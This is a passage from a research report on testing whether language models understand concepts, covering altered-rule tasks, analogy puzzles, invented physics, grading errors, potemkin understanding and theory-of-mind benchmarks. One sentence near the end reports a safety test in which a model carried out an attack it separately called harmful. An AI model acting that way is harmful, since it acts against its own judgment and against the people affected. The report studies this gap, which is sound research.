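Worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition from 48.1% with one example in the prompt to 88.4% with 16. Wu and colleagues emphasise that this was still below the base-10 score of 99.9%, but the improvement is just as informative. Sixteen examples cover a tiny fraction of the 5,184 possible sums of two-digit numbers in base 9, so GPT-4 must have been applying a procedure to the rest. It had most of the ability it needed but did not reliably use it when told only that the base was 9.

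### The dispute over letter strings

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter puzzles for studying how people make analogies. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

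GPT-3's training text was full of the ordinary alphabet, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, repeated the test with the letters in a different order. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version using alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols such as punctuation marks. In an alphabet that begins "a u c d e", for instance, aucd should change to auce.

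On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models got worse, especially with symbols. Mitchell sees this as evidence about understanding. According to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she regards reliably doing the right thing in a new situation as the core of understanding, which is close to the definition used in this report.

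Lewis and Mitchell changed a number puzzle in two ways and found the same contrast with one of them. The solver sees a grid of digits with a blank in the bottom right corner and has to fill it in. On the original version, GPT-4 got 81.0% right and people got 71.5%. When the blank could be anywhere in the grid, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. But when symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4 still scored 79.2%. GPT-4 therefore applied the patterns much better to unfamiliar symbols than to an unfamiliar layout, a difference we wouldn't expect if it simply lacked abstract concepts.

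#### Was counting the obstacle?

The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, answered their critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires converting each letter into its position in the list, and that language models are bad at counting. If so, GPT-4 could have understood the analogy and still given the wrong letter.

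To test this, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used without being told to, to look up each letter's position. It then solved 40 of 60 puzzles that involved moving one place along the alphabet and 30 of 60 that involved moving two. These scores did not differ significantly from those of nearly 200 people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. The puzzles had been online before this version of GPT-4 finished training, so they also tried a new alphabet, and the results barely changed.

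GPT-4's results on one type of puzzle fit their account well. When it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it got nine out of ten puzzles wrong. In those nine, it assumed a gap of one between the letters instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the gap and got the answer right.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that "b" is sixth in a shuffled alphabet to see which letter follows it. Their comprehension check supports this: GPT-4 was 100% accurate when asked for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet and 97% accurate when asked for the previous one, even where letters had moved. A model that can find the next letter doesn't need to count to solve the simplest puzzles, though counting is a more plausible obstacle in puzzles that skip a letter.

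In the experiment with code, Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning too. The improvement might therefore have come from the code, the written reasoning or both. Their finding that GPT-4 could solve many of the altered puzzles in favourable conditions is compatible with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that it often failed in conditions that gave people little trouble.

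Later models have largely settled whether a language model can do the task. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet test to five recent models, and describe no code tool:

| Model | Moving one place | Moving two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
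| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the puzzles with two places, so four of the five models beat them. Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet. The original puzzles have also been public since 2023, so some models may have trained on them, though training on them would not explain why GLM-5.3 did so badly.

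The weaker scores may also exaggerate the failures. On puzzles that involve repairing a sequence with a wrong letter in it, Qwen got 3% right in the version with two places, and GLM got 7%. Long and colleagues counted only the expected answer as correct and did not check for alternatives. In Webb and colleagues' earlier experiment, GPT-4 with code got all ten such puzzles wrong, but each answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

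### When the right answer is unlikely text

Changing a rule usually makes the right answer less probable as text. "27 + 62 = 89" is ordinary, while the correct base-9 sum, "27 + 62 = 100", looks like a mistake. A model trained to predict text might therefore tend to give the ordinary answer even if it has the right procedure.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. The cipher was the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

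In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the right answer was probable text.

### Parallel physical worlds

The tests so far mostly tell the model what has changed. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, made models work out unfamiliar laws of nature for themselves and then use them. He wrote 10 to 12 observations in everyday language for each of three worlds:

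- In the first, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv* instead of *F* = *ma*). A block moves at full speed the moment someone starts pulling it and stops the moment they let go.
- The second follows Aristotle's physics. Heavy things fall faster, smoke rises because up is where it belongs, and the heavens have rules of their own. The models' training text covers this theory well, but nearly always as an example of a mistake.
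- In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. A weight on a spring that swings 10 cm at first swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, with no friction to blame, and a cup's temperature, a top's rotation and the radius of an orbit shrink at the same rate.

Each trial had four stages:

1. Induction: find a set of rules that explains the observations.
2. Formulation: state the rules precisely, including where they apply.
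3. Prediction: use the rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. Review: look for errors in the earlier stages.

Every stage began in a new session, and the model received only its earlier written answers. To pass a trial, it had to pass the first three stages, with every prediction correct. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organised, without needless repetition. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy" to keep standard physics out of the answers. He ran five trials per model in each world:

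| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

#### What went wrong in each world

The totals don't distinguish between very different kinds of failure. In the *F* = *mv* world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules, stated them properly and made correct predictions in all five trials. It failed three of them only because its list of rules was redundant or badly organised. Without the requirement for a concise, well-organised list, the total for this world would be 9 of 15. Gemini's failures are more relevant to whether a model can set aside familiar physics, because it fell back on *F* = *ma* in four of its five trials.

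In Aristotle's world, the models often used modern physics. Claude described some bodies as "denser", although density was a banned concept. It also predicted how a feather would fall in an airless chamber, although a vacuum is impossible in Aristotle's physics. Some of the marking was harsh, because Zhang counted naming a modern idea as using it, even when the model named it to set it aside.

The models made 60 numerical predictions in Decay World. All of them had the right direction, so things that should shrink were predicted to shrink, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang found that the models had typically assumed that energy was the quantity that decayed and had calculated the other quantities from it using standard physics. The models made no errors of this kind in 45 numerical predictions in the *F* = *mv* world.

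However, Decay World's rule can't hold for every quantity at once. If a circle's radius shrinks by 1% in a second, its area must shrink by about 2%, so the radius and the area can't both obey the rule. The same conflict arises for a weight on a spring, because its energy depends on the square of how far it swings. It is therefore reasonable to ask which quantity is fundamental, and Zhang's observations don't fully rule out the wrong answer. The other 37 predictions show that it was at least possible to find the intended reading.

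The failures at the induction stage are easier to interpret. In four of the eight in Decay World, the main fault was that the model did not conclude that a single rate covered all four kinds of system, though it could describe the spring, the cup, the top and the orbit separately. This is the sort of failure one would expect from Wentworth's picture of unconnected knowledge.

Some models predicted correctly after stating the rules wrongly. In Decay World, one Gemini trial failed induction and formulation but passed every prediction, and two Gemini trials in the *F* = *mv* world did the same. Either the model was using a better rule than the one it had written down, or Zhang's standards for stating rules were stricter than the predictions required.

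The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model reported none in its review. Five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the models, and Zhang doesn't claim to rank them. He also didn't test people, and a physics student with a list of banned words might find Decay World hard too.

### New rules in long documents

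Outside the laboratory, unfamiliar rules are more likely to appear in manuals than in puzzles. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CL-bench to test models in this situation. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have, and 1,899 tasks that depended on it. In one, a model has to decide cases under the laws of an invented country. In others, it has to follow the manual for a new product or find a law that describes experimental data.

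To make the knowledge new, the experts invented it, altered something real such as a scientific definition, or took it from obscure or very recent sources. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it could not have been relying on memory. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The hardest category, which includes finding laws in data, had an average of 11.8%.

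These scores are low for a test that supplies everything the model needs, but they don't cleanly measure whether a model can apply a new concept. The documents average about 10,000 tokens, graders check each solution against an average of 16.6 criteria, and half the tasks build on earlier ones. A model could understand the invented law and still fail the task by missing a detail. Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from ignoring something in the document, and that difficulty handling long texts and following instructions also contributed. CL-bench has no matching set of tasks with familiar rules, so it can't separate these problems from the novelty of the content. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

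### What longer reasoning changed

In Wu and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 34% to 24% when the compass was turned by 90°. If a model has not been trained to reason at length, the extra steps can lead it back to the ordinary rule.

Models trained with reinforcement learning use the extra steps better. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of Long and colleagues' puzzles that moved one place along the alphabet, and at high effort it solved 99.2%. It took about 9 seconds per puzzle at low effort and 11 at high effort. Even at low effort, it solved a far higher share than GPT-4 had with code.

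Scores on the ARC grid puzzles had jumped similarly in December 2024. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored about 5% on the original ARC-AGI benchmark. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. Each puzzle has its own rule, so o3 could not have succeeded by memorising answers. But OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so the format was familiar.

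That caveat applies to reinforcement learning generally. A model trained on thousands of puzzles with altered rules may learn a general habit of checking which rule is in force, which would be a gain in understanding, or it may just have been trained on more types of puzzle. Scores on published tests can't distinguish these possibilities. Zhang's results suggest that the habit is still unreliable, because his models were recent and went back to standard-physics answers when the rule was unstated and covered several subjects at once.

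### Is the altered task harder?

A drop in score is evidence about a model's grasp of a concept only if the altered task is otherwise as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to guarantee. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

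Testing people on the same tasks helps show whether a low score reflects a weakness in the model or the difficulty of the task. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, and could only suggest that they would cope with altered rules if they had enough time. Lewis and Mitchell did test people, using letter puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, which combined three complications such as reversed order and doubled letters, GPT-4 got 19.5% right and people got 26.0%, so the model's low score is weak evidence of a failure specific to the model. The gap was much larger on the simplest puzzles, where GPT-4 got 45.2% and people got 75.4%, which is stronger evidence of such a failure.

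A model can appear to be above or below "human level" depending on which people take the test. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, recruited online, did better on the simplest original puzzles than Webb and colleagues' undergraduates had. People also share some of the models' weaknesses. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the right answer in a set of story analogies to remove superficial similarities, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. The set had only 18 stories, so the difference between those drops may be due to chance.

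Another control is to change what the model trains on. Yu and colleagues did this with reversed text and found it no harder than ordinary text for a transformer trained in both directions. A similar experiment for arithmetic would train one network mostly on base 10 and another mostly on base 9, then test each in both bases. If each did worse in its less familiar base by a similar amount, familiarity would be the cause of the difference.

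### When the grader is wrong

Benchmarks sometimes mark correct answers wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated why leading models scored badly on physics benchmarks even though physicists who used them were impressed. They had physicists review questions in their own fields. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that the review found 12 genuine physics errors among 250 answers marked wrong.

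On each of the 250 questions, which came from four benchmarks, every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The reviewers found that 143 of the questions had a faulty reference answer or were badly posed. In another 95, the question was sound and the model's answer was correct, but the grader had rejected it. The model had made genuine errors on the remaining 12. Two more benchmarks, which the team audited differently, brought the total to 19 genuine errors in 308 cases.

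Some of the grading errors were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, where each ball has weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave the model no credit.

Corrected scores were much higher. On the physics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But Ansari and colleagues had dropped 86 of the 202 questions, and the model had failed all 86 in the audit runs. Dropping them could by itself account for the rise. The researchers did not look for flaws in questions the model had passed. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, is more convincing. The reviewers checked every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the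 score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Altered tasks are especially prone to such errors because the people who write them have to work out new answers instead of looking them up. Using a second model as a grader doesn't solve the problem. Zhang had Claude and GPT judge every answer, and a person settled their disagreements. The person sided with GPT in 14 of 17 disagreements in Aristotle's world, and with Claude in 10 of 12 in the *F* = *mv* world. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes reported banned words that did not appear in the answer.

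The physics audit found few genuine errors, but several came from failing to notice that a familiar result no longer applied. In one problem, a projectile explodes and its fragments land at different times. All four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts applied a standard argument about the centre of mass to the landing points, although that argument applies to the fragments' positions at a single instant. In another problem, three attempts took a minus sign that was correct in a paper about a related quantity and used it in a calculation where it was wrong.

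## Tests that compare explaining a concept with using it

Researchers can take a concept out of its usual setting by changing a rule, or they can keep the concept the same and change what the model has to do with it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but used words that didn't rhyme when it tried to write in that scheme. When shown its own lines, it recognised that they didn't rhyme.

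Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, called such failures potemkins, after the façades of Potemkin villages. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers. If they are right, an exam written for people could be a poor test of a language model even if none of the questions were in its training data.

### Why exams work for people

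An exam asks only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues express this formally:

- An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives every relevant string, such as a proposed definition or example, a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *f*₀, is correct.
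- *H* is the set of interpretations that people can have, and *M* is the set that models can have.
- A keystone is a minimal set of strings that singles out the correct interpretation among the human ones. If *f* is in *H* and agrees with *f*₀ on the whole keystone, then *f* = *f*₀.
- A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* agrees with *f*₀ on a keystone but *f* ≠ *f*₀. Each string on which they differ is a potemkin.

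Suppose that people can interpret "haiku" in only the first three of these ways:

| Interpretation | Accepts the 5-7-5 definition | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | No | No | Yes |
| Person who thinks any three lines will do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only a person who interprets "haiku" correctly accepts the definition, so that one question is enough to test a person's understanding and is called a keystone. The model also accepts the definition, but then accepts a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, a failure called a potemkin. Keystone questions are a valid test for models if the set of ways models interpret a concept (*M*) is the same as the set of ways people do (*H*), or at least if *M* contains nothing outside *H*. Otherwise, a good score is weak evidence of understanding, because a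 model could answer every keystone question correctly and still misinterpret the concept. People normally don't have this problem because the range of mistakes they make is limited.

The definition is very strict, because a single wrong answer makes *f* differ from *f*₀. A person who knows what a haiku is but miscounts the syllables in one poem would also meet the definition. *H* therefore has to leave out careless mistakes, and a fair comparison would leave out a model's too. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether the mistake was careless, so the important question is how often models fail compared with people.

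### The potemkin benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They chose 32 concepts, of which 12 were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and 11 were psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

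- classify: decide whether something is an example of the concept;
- generate: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity";
- edit: change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share:

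| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |

The doubling makes classification look like the models' worst task, although they made the fewest errors on it. The doubling accounts for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, it gets half of its guesses wrong, so its error rate is (1 − *k*)/2. Doubling that gives 1 − *k*, the share it had to guess. Under these simple assumptions, the models were guessing on 55% of the classification questions.

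The averages varied widely by subject. On the generation task, the mean potemkin rate across the seven models was about 0.71 for game theory and 0.16 for psychological biases. A game theory prompt could include several requirements, such as a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes, which are those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A model could fail by repeating a number. For biases, the models wrote good examples but classified only about 65% of cases correctly. The cases were Reddit posts, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some cases may have been debatable.

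Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* includes records of individual answers, which contain both real failures and doubtful ones. In one question, John and Alexa each decide whether to dress up for a date, and the models had to change the payoffs to make the game symmetric, so that swapping the players makes no difference. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL left the one unequal pair of payoffs unchanged, at +2 for John and −3 for Alexa, which is clearly wrong. Gemini 2.0 gave both players +2 if they both dress up, +5 if they both dress down and −10 if they differ. This game is symmetric, but the benchmark marks the answer as incorrect.

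In another question, which no model got right, a woman writes that her husband won't try a cake she made. The models had to add a line of dialogue that made it obvious there was no IKEA effect, which is the tendency to value something more because you made it yourself. Many people who could define the effect might not know what to write.

Someone can recite a definition without understanding it, so the researchers also tried stricter tests of understanding. A model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before it was tested on ten more. Performance on those ten improved only modestly, so most of the gap between explaining concepts and using them can't be due to definitions being a weak test.

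### Whether models accept their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate session, each model then judged whether its own texts were examples. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, which the researchers again doubled to get an overall score of 0.22.

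GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with only 1.5% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 was also more consistent, contradicting itself 2% of the time versus 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on 52% of its game theory texts, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a consistent model as one that produces only answers it also accepts as valid. A model that treated nitrogen as a noble gas could meet this definition.

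In the potemkin records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to illustrate the pseudocertainty effect, in which people treat a conditional outcome as certain. It described one game with a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and another with a 75% chance of reaching a second stage where the prize is guaranteed. It wrote that both games gave a 25% chance of winning, although the second gives 75%. Claude later accepted the example, so the test counted it as a success. Many of the texts in the records also state whether they are examples or non-examples, so a model could agree with itself just by reading the label.

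Mancoridis and colleagues' other automatic test started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam:

1. If the model answered a question correctly, it wrote five new questions about the same concept.
2. It answered each new question, and also wrote a version of the answer with a subtle error.
3. In a new session, it graded these answers.

The grades were wrong 31% of the time, which the researchers doubled to get a potemkin rate of 0.62. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect.

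The researchers call this rate a lower bound. A model that disagrees with itself has made a mistake in either answering or grading, but when it approves its own wrong answer, the mistake isn't counted. This reasoning works for counting mistakes, but some of them could be arithmetic slips or failures to insert an error, which are poor evidence of misunderstanding. The two tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but they had two of the three lowest rates on the MMLU questions. The tests therefore probably don't measure a single property called coherence.

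All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models. The closest newer work is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which checked whether ten models contradicted themselves in 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts. Consistency varied with the model and the type of test. For example, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as having certain attributes, then denied that it had all of them. The problem therefore continued in at least one later generation of models, but the paper doesn't show whether the rates of 0.55 and 0.40 still hold.

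### People on the same kind of test

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that potemkins are not human mistakes, but that claim needs a comparison with people, and they didn't test any. To answer the worry that their questions were too hard, they give selected examples of errors that people wouldn't make. The ABAB case is convincing, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply, which is why teachers set problems as well as asking for definitions. The benchmark shows that models define concepts better than they use them, but not that the gap is larger than a person's or different in kind.

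Explaining a concept can also be harder than using it, for both people and models. Most native speakers, for example, use grammar they can't explain. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 models scored higher on a direct measure of linguistic competence than on questions about the language. In the languages with the most training text, this gap shrank from 0.228 to 0.038 as the models grew.

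#### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, compared models with people. They treat understanding as the ability to manipulate a stored representation to answer questions, and divide it into five levels. One of their two test cases is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two others. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3, the last remainder before 0.

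| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get simple cases right | Find the GCD of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show every step | Find the GCD of 462 and 948 with working |
| 3 | Give instructions that work for any input | Write the algorithm as code |
| 4 | Find an example with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 |
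| 5 | Reason about changes to the algorithm or its input | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds divisions |

The answer to the level 4 example is 34, and the answer to the level 5 example is no, because 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one. A fixed script could pass the first three levels, and Reid and Vempala regard only the last two as deep understanding.

They gave the questions to students at a leading computer science university and analysed the answers of 23, leaving out those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who skipped most of the questions. The students' scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 5. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the last two levels, which suggests that the scale measures depth. People, too, therefore normally do worse at reasoning about a method than at carrying it out.

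GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students, except at level 5, where the students did significantly better. It scored higher than the undergraduates at levels 3 to 5. Reid and Vempala decline to conclude that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than the undergraduates did, because the sample was small and the students may have been tired.

The models were better at writing code for an algorithm than at carrying it out, while the opposite was true of the students. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the knowing-doing gap and notes that running the model's code in an external interpreter avoids it. A model's good score at level 3 is therefore weak evidence about its ability at level 2, even though the scale treats level 3 as more advanced. This supports the potemkin framework's main point, that an answer which is good evidence about a person may be poor evidence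 about a model.

The clearest failure involved the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network, such as water through pipes. It repeatedly looks for a path with spare capacity and sends more along it. Reid and Vempala asked students and models for a network on which the algorithm would find exactly six such paths. The easy answer is to connect the start and the end by six separate routes. Six of the nine students who had this question gave that answer, and the other three didn't try. None of the networks from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o allowed more than five paths. The models could describe the algorithm but missed an answer that didn't require running it, though newer models may well find it.

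### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people and to use them to make sense of what people do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test these two parts separately with 1,147 very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

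- Is Mary aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might prompt a model to consider Mary's point of view. Guessing would score 50% on each question:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
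| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is far below the score expected from guessing, so it usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. Telling a model to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o considered in its written reasoning what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control.

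GPT-5's results suggest that the setting matters. In a classic test of false belief, someone moves an object while a character is away, and the solver estimates how likely the character is to look in each container. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the correct container a probability of about 100% in every condition, while GPT-4o's answers were erratic. GPT-5 can use a false belief to predict behaviour in this format, which psychologists have written about for decades, but it often failed to do so when the scenario was set in a supermarket.

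SimpleToM could exaggerate the gap because the character lacks the important information in every story, so "no" is always the right answer to the awareness question. A model that tends to say "no" will do well without considering the story. Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion weights scored 91.8% on awareness, more than the reasoning model o1-mini (87.8%), and it's hard to believe that it understood better what people know. Adding stories in which the character does know would fix this. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent than models across the three questions. However, this comparison favours people because the dataset includes only the stories that all three human annotators considered valid, about a third of the total.

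*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied the gap in three smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness but only 27.5% on the other two questions combined. Gu and colleagues had tested a model of the same name on the same stories, and it scored 88.1% on awareness and an average of 46.6% on the other two. Much of the difference may be because Saxena and colleagues took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of having it write one. The gap is large in both studies, at about 72 percentage points in Saxena's and 42 in Gu's.

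### Missing ability and unused ability

A model that recognises that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but predicts that she will report it, might be unable to predict her actions from what she knows, or it might have that ability and fail to use it. Saxena and colleagues compare these two hypotheses. A better prompt may be enough if the model already has the ability, but otherwise it needs better training.

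The most informative test is a reminder that Gu and colleagues devised. Before the model answers the second or third question, it receives the awareness question again with its own answer. This adds no new facts about the story, but it does suggest that awareness is relevant:

| Model | Behaviour, without and with reminder | Judgment, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% → 96.9% | 24.9% → 84.1% |
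| GPT-4o | 49.5% → 82.8% | 15.3% → 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% → 63.2% | 26.2% → 34.0% |

Claude could evidently make most of these inferences but had not been making them. The same is true of Llama for some predictions of behaviour, but its judgments stayed well below chance. An unused ability can therefore explain a model's failures on one question while its failures on the other remain unexplained.

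Saxena and colleagues warn that if a model improves when given help, this doesn't prove it already had all the knowledge it needed, because the help may have supplied some. When they added a similar story to the prompt, with a question about behaviour and its answer, Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0% on predicting behaviour but fell to 14.0% on judgments. If the example had made Llama consider what the character knew, both should have improved. Llama may instead have learned which kind of answer to give.

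If one attempt to improve a model's score fails, that doesn't prove the model lacks the ability. On a test of nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks, researchers briefly trained Qwen 2.5 7B on answered questions about the same story before each new question. Its accuracy stayed at 40.7%. When they put the same answered questions in the prompt instead, its accuracy reached 60.6%.

Evidence for a missing ability is stronger when a model has all the relevant information and still fails. In a test called DynToM, characters' beliefs and feelings change over five scenes, and the model has to say how. Saxena and colleagues gave three small models a table of the correct mental states in every scene. Qwen's overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B from 13.0% to 14.5%, about the same as guessing. Failure to work out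 the mental states therefore can't be the main problem, though another prompt might still help. The three models have between 7 and 20 billion weights, so these results are a weak guide to the leading models.

By this report's definition of understanding, a model that has an ability but doesn't use it still falls short. Using a concept in a new setting includes noticing that it is relevant, since nobody tells the model this outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar gap in a 2026 safety test, where a model carried out an attack that it often called harmful when asked separately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, likewise found that models often represented information about a task more reliably internally than they reflected it in their behaviour.

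The same split can occur in medicine. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical cases written by physicians. In its answers, the model identified only 45.1% of the hazardous cases. A simple classifier that used the model's internal values as input almost always ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one. But the researchers had trained that classifier on cases with known answers, so its success shows that the information was present, but not that the model could use it.

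## Evidence from inside the network

The classifier that separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones used the numbers inside the model, not its answers. Researchers can look for many other concepts in the same way. They can also change the numbers to check whether the model uses the concepts they find. Many rules can fit the same training data, and this work, called mechanistic interpretability, can help show which of them a model has learned.

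### Finding a concept and testing what it does

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that a point lies further along the "bridge" direction when the text is about bridges. These directions are called features.

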